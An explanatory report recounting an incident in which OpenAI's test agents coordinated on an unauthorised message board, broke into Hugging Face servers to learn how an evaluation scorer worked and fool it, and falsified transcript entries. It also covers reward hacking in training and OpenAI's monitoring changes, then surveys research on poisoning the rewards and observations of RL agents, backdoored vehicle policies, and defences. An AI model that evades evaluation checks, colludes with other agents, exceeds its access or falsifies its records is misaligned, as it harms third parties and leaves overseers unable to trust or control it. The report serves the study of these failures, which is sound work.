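| 4–6 July | The agents' activity puts the shared service out of action, and OpenAI rebuilds it |
| 7–8 July | Cyber evaluations resume, and agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
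| 20–21 July | OpenAI links the intrusion to its agents and says so publicly |

According to METR, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test. OpenAI found that the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

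Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that an internal team had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders responsible for responding to the outage in July didn't know the board existed.

### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI first said, in July, that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to get the test answers. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out how much the August reports changed that account.

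METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents already had a way to produce the right flag for any task. They doubted that the right flag would be enough, because they had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended vulnerability. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and less to steal answers.

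The agents were trying to evade a check that didn't exist. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym only compared flags, so they could have received full marks by submitting what they already had. OpenAI wrote that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI still says the search for solutions online was a primary cause. The two explanations are compatible if the agents' aims changed over time. METR traces the first interest in Hugging Face to an agent looking for a dataset of another model's attempts at similar tasks, and OpenAI agrees that many agents continued the attack days after they had the correct flag. METR's explanation fits the attack itself better, because agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them.

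METR's evidence is extensive but has weaknesses. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR found that its analysis often reflected the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, although METR says that any removal important to the conclusions is noted in the text.

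### An evaluation score is not a training reward

OpenAI calls the agents' conduct "reward hacking", but ExploitGym was being used to evaluate the models, not to train them. Evaluation scores, unlike training rewards, don't change a model's policy, so the agents can't have been learning to exploit a faulty reward during the attack. If rewards played a part, they did so earlier, by making the models more inclined to pursue a high score by any available means.

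OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the results. The agent gained access to where the library was stored, copied it and submitted the copy, which earned a positive reward. In another task, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, but the page had no way to do this. The agent obtained administrator access to the machine and changed the time, and again earned a positive reward.

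In both cases the verifier checked only the result, not how the agent reached it. The same gap lets a deleted feature pass as a repair. Tasks with no honest solution make the problem worse. OpenAI had set some by accident, including a spreadsheet exercise that depended on files the agent couldn't open. If OpenAI's training resembles GRPO, the model learns nothing when every attempt at such a task is honest, because all of them score 0, but a single successful cheat gets the largest possible advantage.

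OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more frequent during a run that contributed to the research model. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as common overall, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. OpenAI says that the reinforcement of this behaviour "may have contributed" to what the model did in the evaluation.

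That caution is justified. Cheating would increase if the reward encouraged it, but a more capable model would also find more ways to cheat. To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without rewarding the cheats and run the same evaluation, and it reports no such experiment. METR can't confirm the link between the reward and the cheating because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour.

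OpenAI had also deliberately trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and this training probably mattered. These qualities are useful when a model has a solvable task and permission to collaborate.

The evaluation's design was a separate cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that an OpenAI model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

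### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources and to stay within their permissions when they come across exposed passwords.

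A reward for stopping discourages cheating only if the agent expects to earn more by stopping than by cheating. Suppose an agent is stuck, with a 10 percent chance of solving the task honestly and a 60 percent chance that the task is broken. Solving it earns 1 point, and correctly reporting a broken task earns half a point. On average, stopping to report the task as broken then earns 0.3 points and honest effort earns 0.1, but a cheat that always passes earns 1. If the grader deducts a point for each cheat it catches, leaving the agent with nothing, it has to catch more than 70 percent of cheats for stopping to be the better choice.

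The grader also has to distinguish broken tasks from very hard ones. Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be solvable but very hard, and if the grader treats them all as broken, it rewards the model for giving up on the hardest tasks.

Checking how a model reached its result also creates an incentive to falsify the record. The agents in July expected such a check, and METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined, though these entries were all small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those systems read a different record from the one METR received.

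Other changes don't depend on rewards. OpenAI restricted access to the research model, moved untrusted code into more isolated environments and reduced internet access. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account. It also found that the instructions and software around its commercial products can make models more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in ExploitGym. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once will still see some rare behaviour.

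OpenAI now requires automated monitors to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or evaluation. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says the present monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the July incident in mind, so this is weaker evidence of how quickly it would notice a different kind of incident.

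## Tampering with rewards and observations during training

Even a sound reward function can train a bad policy if an outsider changes the rewards before they reach the learning program, or changes the observations from which software computes them. Researchers have done this to simulated vehicles and to agents defending emulated computer networks.

### Who could alter a reward

How an attacker can tamper with rewards depends on how the program learns. Huang and colleagues point out that a program learning in real time receives its rewards over a communication channel, where an attacker can inject false data or jam the signal so that no reward arrives. If the program learns from stored experience, anyone who can edit that data can change the rewards in it.

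An attacker may be able to manipulate the reward without breaking into the training system. If software computes the reward from detectors, the attacker can mislead them, for example by sending suspicious traffic to a healthy machine. If the reward depends on people's judgements, one of those people can answer dishonestly.

| Deployment | Stored data and training servers | Misleading events | Human feedback |
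|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | Anyone who can write to the simulator, its logs or the training server | None from outside, since the simulator generates every event | Only if people rate the runs |
| Test network or emulation | The same people | Anyone who can run programs on the test machines, usually just the experimenters | Only if people rate the runs |
| Field test | The same people | Other road users or network users, if their actions enter the training data | The safety driver, in a test like Wayve's in 2018 |
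| Production, frozen policy | Anyone who can edit the recordings that train the next version | Events staged near the cars or on the network, if they enter those recordings | Customers, if the developer turns their reports into rewards |
| Production, still learning | Anyone who can edit the live system's data | Anyone active on the road or network, for as long as the system runs | Users or operators whose responses count as rewards |

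The table is based on how such systems work, not on evidence about particular companies, which seldom disclose who can write to their training data. Tesla, for instance, collects fleet recordings and drivers' reasons for taking over, but has not said that it uses either to calculate rewards.

The attacks described below all took place in simulators or emulators, not on deployed cars or network defences. Reward tampering in a deployed system could be hard to recognise, because a poisoned reward can produce the same behaviour as a badly designed one.

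### A defender for a software-defined network

In a software-defined network, a central program called the controller decides how every switch forwards traffic, so a defender can cut off a machine by sending the controller an instruction. In *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking*, Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) trained agents to defend such a network and then attacked the agents' training. They emulated the network in Mininet, and nobody relied on it for real work.

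The network has 32 nodes, or machines, and 48 links. The attacker starts with three nodes and has to take over every node on the way to a critical server. The agent receives a list of 80 ones and zeros showing whether each node is compromised and whether each link is on. It can isolate and patch a node, reconnect one, move the critical server or do nothing, which gives it 68 possible actions. The detection system finds 90 percent of compromised nodes and raises no false alarms until someone tampers with it.

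The researchers trained one agent with DDQN, which estimates the value of each action and picks the one with the highest value, and another with A3C, which learns a probability for each action. Both learned to protect the server by isolating four nodes, though they chose different ones. The DDQN agent preserved 21 nodes and the A3C agent 20. A node counts as preserved if the attacker doesn't hold it and it can still reach the server.

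The 2018 paper describes the reward in words. A year later, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, gave a formula for a network of 100 nodes. The agent receives −1 if the attacker takes the critical server or if the agent tries something impossible, such as isolating a node that it has already isolated. Otherwise the reward at step t is

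r = 1 − αβᵗ(U/N) − βᵗr_cC − r_mM.

U is the number of nodes that can't reach the critical server, N is the number of nodes in the network, and C is the number the attacker has taken in this step. M is 1 if the agent moves the server and 0 otherwise. The weights are α, r_c and r_m. β is at least 1 and can make the penalties grow during the run, which gives the agent a reason to act early.

Suppose, hypothetically, that α is 1 and r_c is 0.05. If eight of 100 nodes are cut off and the attacker takes one more, the reward is 1 − 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.87 when β is 1. When β is 1.05, the reward for the same situation at step 20 is about 0.66.

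This formula has a gap like the one in the official CAGE 2 reward. The formula penalises a compromised node only once, when the attacker takes it, but penalises an isolated node at every step until the agent reconnects it. So the agent can score higher by leaving an intruder alone if the intruder isn't going to spread.

### Flipping the sign of a reward

The simplest way to corrupt a reward is to turn plus into minus. Suppose an attacker does this to a share f of all rewards, chosen at random. An action with a true reward of r then brings r with probability 1 − f and −r with probability f, so the average reward the agent learns from is

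(1 − f)r + f(−r) = (1 − 2f)r.

Say that isolating an infected node truly earns 0.8 and waiting earns 0.3.

| Share of rewards flipped | Average for isolating | Average for waiting | Better by the reported rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.30 | Isolating |
| 5% | 0.72 | 0.27 | Isolating |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.06 | Isolating |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| 60% | −0.16 | −0.06 | Waiting |

Random flips reverse the preference only when they affect more than half of all rewards. Below that, they shrink every average reward by the same factor and add noise. With 5 percent flipped, the reward for isolating the node has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the agent needs more experience to learn which action is better.

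An attacker who wants to change only one decision needs far fewer flips. If the agent collects 100,000 experiences and isolates this particular node in 200 of them, flipping 63 of those 200 rewards brings the average reward for isolating it below 0.3. That is 0.063 percent of all experiences, while random flipping would have to change more than 50 percent.

In 2018 Han and colleagues tested an attack in which the attacker could flip the sign of up to 5 percent of all rewards, between one and five in each training update. The attacker chose the flips that would most increase the agent's loss, rather than flipping rewards at random or targeting one decision. The loss is the squared difference between the value the network predicted for an action and the value implied by the reward and the next state. Suppose the network predicted 0.9, the reward is 0.2 and the next state is worth 0.5 after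 discounting. The implied value is 0.7, which is 0.2 below the prediction, so the loss is 0.04. Flipping the reward to −0.2 lowers the implied value to 0.3, which is 0.6 below the prediction, and raises the loss to 0.36.

The attack increased the loss, but the DDQN agent reportedly still learned the best actions after a delay, which was sometimes significant. This is probably because the attack flips rewards wherever the network's predictions are worst at that moment, so the flips spread over many decisions instead of building up on one. In the example above, 5 percent of rewards is 5,000 flips, about 80 times as many as the attacker needed, so this result does not show that an agent can safely tolerate 5 percent of false rewards.

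Huang and colleagues describe a proof by two of them that if an attacker changes no reward by more than δ, no learned value changes by more than δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If the best action leads the next best by 1 point, an attacker who wants to reverse them has to move one of the two values by at least half a point. This requires changing some reward by at least 0.05 when γ is 0.9, but only 0.005 when γ is 0.99. A real attack may need larger changes. Still, an agent that plans far ahead can be easier to mislead, because the effect of a small false reward adds up over more steps. The same two researchers found that poisoning the reward in one state can change what the agent learns to do in many others.

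### False readings about infected machines

Han and colleagues did much more damage by falsifying what the agent observed. At each step the attacker makes one compromised node look clean and one clean node look compromised. To choose the nodes, it finds the action the agent would rate highest in the true state. It then tries a false reading for each node in turn and keeps the two that most lower the agent's rating of that action.

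The agent learns from this false picture and from whatever reward goes with it. The reward can change too, since it depends partly on how many nodes the attacker holds. (One hidden infection and one invented infection can cancel out in that count, so the reward might look normal while the agent learns about the wrong machines.)

When the attacker could falsify any two nodes at each step, the average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for the DDQN agent and from 20 to 4.9 for the A3C agent. This version is unrealistic because the attacker would need influence over a large part of the network. The researchers therefore restricted the attacker to two nodes that it could make look infected and two that it could make look clean. This weakened the attack, but on average the agents still preserved less than half as many nodes as they had without the tampering.

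The attacker didn't need access to the defender's agent either. It could train its own agent to choose the false readings and do almost as much harm, even if the two agents used different algorithms. Keeping the defender's network secret therefore gives little protection. An attacker that knew the defending agent's final sequence of actions, and tried to keep the agent from learning that sequence, did even more harm. Pushing the agent towards a particular wrong action worked less well.

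The attack also worked when the attacker tampered with only the first three steps of each run. This restriction is fairly loose, because the whole defence consists of isolating four nodes.

In the 2019 paper, Han and colleagues compared four kinds of tampering and chose this one as the most effective. The others were changing about 5 percent of rewards, falsifying states at random, and falsifying states so as to lower the agent's rewards. They based this choice on preliminary experiments that they did not report. Their 2018 results support ranking it above changing rewards, but the comparison was uneven, because the attacker could change at most 5 percent of rewards but, in the main experiments, could change the observations in every experience.

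The 2019 experiments also weakened the attacker by hiding part of the network, which has 100 nodes and 172 links. In one set-up the attacker knew 34 nodes and 46 links, and in the other 51 nodes and 80 links. It could spread only along links it knew. Without tampering, the best defence preserved 92 nodes in the first set-up and 82 in the second.

The attacker trained its own agent on the part of the network it could see and used that agent to choose false readings. The attack generally did more harm when the attacker knew half the network than when it knew a third, probably because its agent then resembled the defender's more closely. In the strongest version, the attacker gave up to four false readings a step, making two nodes from a list of eight look infected and both nodes on a list of two look clean. The defender lost the critical server in almost every experiment.

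### Undoing the false readings

Han and colleagues first tried to defend the agent by reinforcing its own choices. Whenever the agent chose an action rather than taking one at random, and received a positive reward, they raised that reward by 5 percent, up to a maximum of 1. The idea is that early in an attack the agent's preferred action is probably still right, so the extra reward offsets the attacker's effort to discourage it. This helped the DDQN agent considerably against one version of the attack on the 32-node network, but it did not work well on the 100-node network.

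This approach is a form of reward shaping with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. Its weakness is that it gives the agent extra reward for whatever it already prefers, including its mistakes.

Their second defence, inversion, reverses the attacker's search. The attacker looks for false readings that make the agent's best action look worse. The defender starts with the action that looks best in the state it has received, and searches all the nodes for changes that would make that action look even better. It treats the nodes it finds as the ones the attacker probably falsified, reverses their readings, and trains on the corrected state, either alone or alongside the original.

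The defender doesn't need to know which nodes the attacker can see or falsify. It has to guess how many readings are false, but the guess doesn't have to be right. The researchers tested guesses that were too low, correct and too high against the strongest attack. The defender lost the critical server in less than 30 percent of experiments on average, down from almost 100 percent.

Inversion also did little harm when there was no attack. In most cases the agent still learned the best defence, and when the DDQN agent didn't, it preserved one node fewer. But the method treats observations unfavourable to the agent's plan as false, so it could do more harm on a network where infections often appear in unexpected places.

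The defence also makes training much slower because it searches every node at every training step, and the network had only 100 nodes. The attacker used the same method whether or not the defence was present. An attacker that knew about inversion might choose false readings that the defender's search would leave unchanged.

### Misleading a defender through ordinary activity

Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues (2021), from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, doubt that attackers would tamper with the data directly. They designed FARLAND, a framework for training network defenders in simulated and emulated networks, partly to study a threat they consider more realistic.

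They object to Han and colleagues' approach because a defender's observations come from logs, databases and network traffic, which organisations can protect by other means, such as encryption. An intruder able to rewrite all of these would already be so powerful that it would hardly need to mislead the defence agent first. A more likely attacker would leave the records accurate and change what happens on the network. For example, it could use machines it controls to copy files and open connections as an ordinary user would, or replace programs on them so that legitimate tasks fail.

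Tampering can corrupt a reward even if every number in it is correct. Suppose a defender earns 1 point for isolating a machine that is stealing data and loses 0.5 points for isolating one that isn't. If half of all large file transfers are thefts, isolating the machine each time earns 0.25 points on average. The attacker then starts many harmless transfers, until only one in five is a theft. Isolating now loses 0.2 points on average, and the agent learns to ignore large transfers. The preference reverses when thefts fall below a third of large transfers.

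According to Molina-Markham and colleagues, an attacker who wants to do this systematically must find the observation that would mislead the agent most, then find actions on the network that are likely to produce it. For the second step, they suggest using probabilistic programs, which can estimate what sequence of events most probably led to a given observation.

The demonstration was small, with a defending agent on a ten-node network. The agent could isolate machines or move them to a decoy network, and it observed counts of events such as file copies, logins and failed requests. Against an attacker who used only known techniques, the best agents learned to let the attacker steal worthless files from the decoy. When the attacker mixed in ordinary-looking actions, the agent failed to learn a suitable policy and the attacker stole the real files most of the time. Deception can therefore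 spoil the training of an agent that does well without it, but the demonstration doesn't show that an attacker can choose what the agent learns instead.

The argument about encryption is only partly convincing, because encryption can protect a log entry on its way to the defender but can't stop a compromised machine from sending a false one. In Han and colleagues' restricted attack on the 32-node network, the nodes the attacker made look clean were among the three it had controlled from the start. An attacker could quite plausibly hide an infection on a machine it already controls. Making a healthy machine look infected by editing records is harder, so the indirect method seems more realistic for that.

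Both groups consider a defender that trains while attackers are active, so freezing a policy trained in a trusted simulator would avoid this kind of poisoning.

### Backdoors and poisoned rewards in simulated vehicles

A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a model and later activates with a particular input, the trigger. In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) put backdoors into a policy that controls a car's speed to prevent traffic jams. They worked only in a simulator, following the same line of research as the Nashville test.

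The reward for the original policy has two parts, each with a maximum of 1. One is highest when all the cars drive at the desired speed, and the other when none of them changes speed. On a simulated 230-metre circular road with 21 vehicles, the policy removed stop-and-go waves in about 50 seconds.

The attack does not change this reward. The attacker records how the trained policy responds to ordinary traffic, adds examples that pair a certain combination of speeds and distance with a harmful action, and retrains the policy on the mixture. The researchers used 80,000 ordinary samples and 800 that model the trigger conditions. The attacker then supplies the altered policy to the user, so the attack threatens anyone who gets a trained policy from someone else.

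The triggers are ordinary traffic situations that another driver can create. In one attack, the car ahead slowed to 3.64 metres per second when it was about 13 metres away. The original policy would have accelerated very slightly, but the altered one braked at 2.1 metres per second squared and sped up again a few seconds later. Within half a minute, stop-and-go waves had returned and some cars had stopped.

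The other attack makes the car hit the attacker's vehicle in front. The attacker can then claim on the insurance, because in many countries the driver behind is always at fault. In one run, the controlled car was travelling at 3.99 m/s, 2.17 metres behind the attacker, who was travelling at 2.23 m/s. The original policy would have braked at 2.98 m/s², and the gap would have shrunk by only about half a metre. Under the altered policy, the car accelerated at 0.78 m/s² and crashed a second later. The attack succeeded in all 20 simulations with different starting conditions.

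Ordinary performance tests would have missed the change, because without the trigger the altered policy had an average return of 468.2, against 469.2 for the original. Filtering the training data for unusual values might not have helped either, because Wang and colleagues chose triggers that were no further from typical traffic than much of the genuine data.

A separate safety system, like the Nashville cars' factory cruise control, would probably have prevented the crash. It would have helped less against the congestion attack, since braking for no reason doesn't bring a car too close to the one ahead.

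Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ma and colleagues attacked the rewards of a simulated vehicle that learned from stored data. The learning program used the data to estimate how the vehicle moves and what reward each situation brings, then calculated the best way to drive. The attacker could read the data, knew the learning method and could change any reward. The attacker looked for the smallest total change that would make the program choose the attacker's target policy.

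The vehicle ended up at a position the attacker had chosen, although each recorded reward had changed only slightly. The attacker coordinated the changes so that together they moved the point where the program expected the highest reward, whereas random changes of the same size would mostly have cancelled out. Calculating such changes becomes impractical for very large sets of recordings, and other researchers have since worked on attacks that alter rewards one at a time during training.

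Attackers can also mislead a vehicle without touching its data, much as Molina-Markham and colleagues expect them to do on networks. Huang and colleagues describe another study in which an attacker could control the path of a vehicle trained with reinforcement learning just by moving obstacles on the road in a planned sequence. That attack took place during testing and left the policy unchanged.

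### Finding traces of a poisoned reward

An attacker who changes rewards as little as possible leaves a pattern that a defender can use. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the attacker knows the whole task and wants the program to learn one particular policy. The attacker changes the rewards just enough to make that policy the best by a fixed margin. Rival policies whose scores the attacker had to lower therefore end up exactly that margin behind.

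For example, a car might have to choose among three routes, and an attacker might want it to take the second by a margin of 1 point.

| Route | True reward | Poisoned reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 8.5 |
| Second | 8 | 9.5 |
| Third | 3 | 3 |

A car without a defence takes the second route and actually earns 8. A defender that knows the margin sees that the first route is exactly 1 point behind. It can't tell how much the attacker changed, but it knows that the attacker added the same amount to the second route as it took from the first. Tossing a coin to choose between the two routes therefore earns 9 on average, however large the change was, which is more than any other choice guarantees.

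Banihashem and colleagues extend this reasoning to tasks with many steps. Their method finds the policy with the best worst-case result across all the true reward functions that could have led to the poisoned one. They prove that this policy always does at least as well on the true rewards as it appears to do on the poisoned ones. The attacker's policy can do arbitrarily badly on the true rewards.

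In a test with four states, the best policy scored 0.34 on the true rewards, the attacker's policy scored −0.42 and the defender's scored 0.03, so the defence recovered somewhat more than half of the score lost to the attack. (The paper gives −0.42 as the attacker's policy's score on the poisoned rewards, but the comparison makes sense only if the two scores for that policy were swapped.)

The defender usually won't know the attacker's margin and has to assume an upper limit. The defence works as well as if the margin were known, provided the limit is at least as high as the margin, but has no effect if the limit is lower. In the example, an attacker who wants a margin of 2 changes the first two rewards to 8 and 10. A defender looking for margins of up to 1 finds nothing suspicious and takes the second route. To defeat the defence, the attacker only had to change each reward by 2 points,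 instead of 1.5 for a margin of 1.

Setting a very high limit also has a drawback. If 8.5 and 9.5 were the true rewards, the coin toss would lose half a point on average. The defender can't tell from the rewards alone whether anyone has tampered with them.

The method also depends on precise numbers. Random noise added after the attack hides the exact margins, and it weakened the defence in tests. Those tests used tasks with at most 18 states, and the method requires knowing how each action leads from one state to the next. The state of Han and colleagues' smaller network is described by 80 ones and zeros, which gives about 10²⁴ possible states. Defending an agent in a network like that would require approximations, and the method's guarantees have not been proved for them.

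Researchers have continued to study attacks, including in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), but none of the 15 defence agents that Vyas and colleagues reviewed had faced attacks on its learning algorithm.
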